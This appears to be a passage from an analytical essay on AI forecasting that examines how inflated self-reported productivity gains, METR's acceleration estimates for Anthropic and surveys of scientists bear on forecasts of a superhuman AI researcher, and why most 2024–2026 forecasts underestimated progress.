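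Lifland and colleagues accepted that the employees probably overestimated their speedup, but argued that the trend would still hold unless the exaggeration had grown significantly. This is correct if people always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. If Anthropic's staff always reported twice the real gain, the real gain rose from 0.125 to 1.5, which is still a 12-fold increase. The forecaster would start from too high a level but have the right doubling time. Since the starting level would be one doubling too high, and each doubling takes five months, the forecast would be five months too early.

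Suppose instead that staff reported the gain accurately in the first survey but reported twice the real gain in the second. The real gain then rose only sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5, doubling every 2.7 months instead of every two. A forecast based on the reported gains would place every future doubling too soon, so the further away a milestone is, the larger the error in its forecast date.

An exaggeration can distort the trend in speedups even if it is constant on another scale, such as time saved. Speedups of 1.25 and 4 correspond to 20% and 75% less time. If staff overestimated their time savings by 20 percentage points in both surveys, the real savings were 0% and 55%, and the speedup rose from 1 to 2.2. The gain would then have no doubling time, because it started at zero.

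There is also reason to expect the exaggeration to grow even if people's judgement stays the same. From the first to the second of METR's two examples of an engineer who writes documents and code, the gain on the day's new mix of tasks quadrupled, while the gain in value only tripled. Someone who correctly reported the gain on the new mix each time would make AI's contribution seem to grow faster than it had. This should affect Anthropic's spring 2026 poll less if staff followed its instruction to leave out work they wouldn't have done without AI.

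### The November 2026 revision

Three months later, the group changed its forecast much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of that speedup by November had been less than 4%.

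By Greenblatt's formulas, Anthropic's researchers would have to work about 3.7 times as fast for progress to be 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the speedup its staff had reported in the spring.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the doubling comes from comparing Anthropic's recent progress on a benchmark index with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, so it doesn't depend on how fast employees felt they were working. The 80% is much less certain, because METR had to judge how much of the change would have happened without AI. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check that judgement.

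Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed development.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much research work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
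| Extend the growth in self-reported speedups | Mid-2028 |

The method that uses self-reports most directly gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues warn the reported speedups may be too high, but they also think assuming exponential growth may be too cautious. Without the self-reports, their forecast would still have moved to 2027.

Discounting only the older self-reports leads to an earlier forecast, because a lower speedup in the past implies faster growth to the same speedup today. In another calculation, Lifland and colleagues looked at how much the research speedup had risen for each point on the benchmark index. If the reported speedups were accurate, the superhuman researcher would arrive in December 2027. If AI had barely helped a year earlier and all the acceleration had come since, it would arrive in July.

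### Hours saved by scientists

Survey responses from scientists in other fields show why a forecaster can't treat time saved as a measure of progress. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They mostly spent that time on more research, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

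If these scientists work 40 hours a week, saving seven hours means they now do in 40 hours what would have taken 47 without AI, a speedup of about 1.18. Nobody timed the same work without AI, so the survey can't show whether that figure is right. Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Scientists who forgot to subtract checking time would have reported too large a saving. Google, which sells AI models, ran the study with Google DeepMind and researchers at MIT.

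Research may have sped up even though the backlogs are growing. Suppose a laboratory used to generate ten hypotheses a month and test eight, so its backlog grew by two. With AI, it generates 20 and tests ten. The backlog now grows by ten a month, although the laboratory is testing 25% more than before. If it still tested only eight, the backlog would grow by 12, and a survey question about whether the backlog had grown couldn't distinguish the two cases.

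The backlogs suggest that AI has helped more with producing hypotheses than with testing them. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still limited by tasks AI may not yet do well. These include physical experiments, since writing a protocol in half the time doesn't make cells grow faster. AI researchers mostly run their experiments on computers, so computing power is more likely to be their main limit, but the survey can't show how tight that limit is.

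In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. The respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for academics, so they probably thought better of AI than most scientists do. More than half of the average participant's scientific messages to ChatGPT were for reading and writing. Liao and colleagues point out that speeding up some tasks may do little for science overall if other essential tasks still limit progress.

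### Why most forecasts were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, even though people in some studies overestimated AI's help. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

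| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

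The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

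These misses are correlated. AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, expected the pace to fall at least partway back to its earlier rate. It didn't, so their forecasts were too low on many measures at once. But Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far, and AI 2027 was too high on a software benchmark. It expected a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

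People can overestimate how much AI helps them and underestimate how fast it is improving because these are separate judgements. The first compares a day's work with how it would have gone without AI, and the second compares today's models with those of a year or two from now. Machine-learning experts expected AI to save much more time than it did in METR's first trial, while AI researchers surveyed a few months earlier thought major results in mathematics were decades away.

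AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, and the estimate had to be lowered. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI can advance quickly even when it gives researchers little help, because companies can also improve their models by using more computing power.

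Forecasters shouldn't discount everything that people in the AI industry say by the same amount. METR's first trial gives a reason to doubt an engineer's report of working four times as fast, but much less reason to doubt the same engineer's prediction of what next year's models will be able to do. Todd's results suggest that heavily discounting such predictions would have made them less accurate.

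Discounting reported speedups also changes a forecast less when progress itself can be measured. Suppose a company is advancing at twice its old pace. One forecaster believes the speedup its staff report and credits AI with a factor of 1.7, which leaves 1.18 for everything else. Another credits AI with only 1.2 and attributes the remaining 1.67 to other causes, such as more computing power. If the pace stays where it is, both expect a milestone that was six years away at the old pace to arrive in three. They disagree about how the pace will change: the first expects better AI to keep raising it, while the second expects it to fall if the company can no longer buy enough chips.
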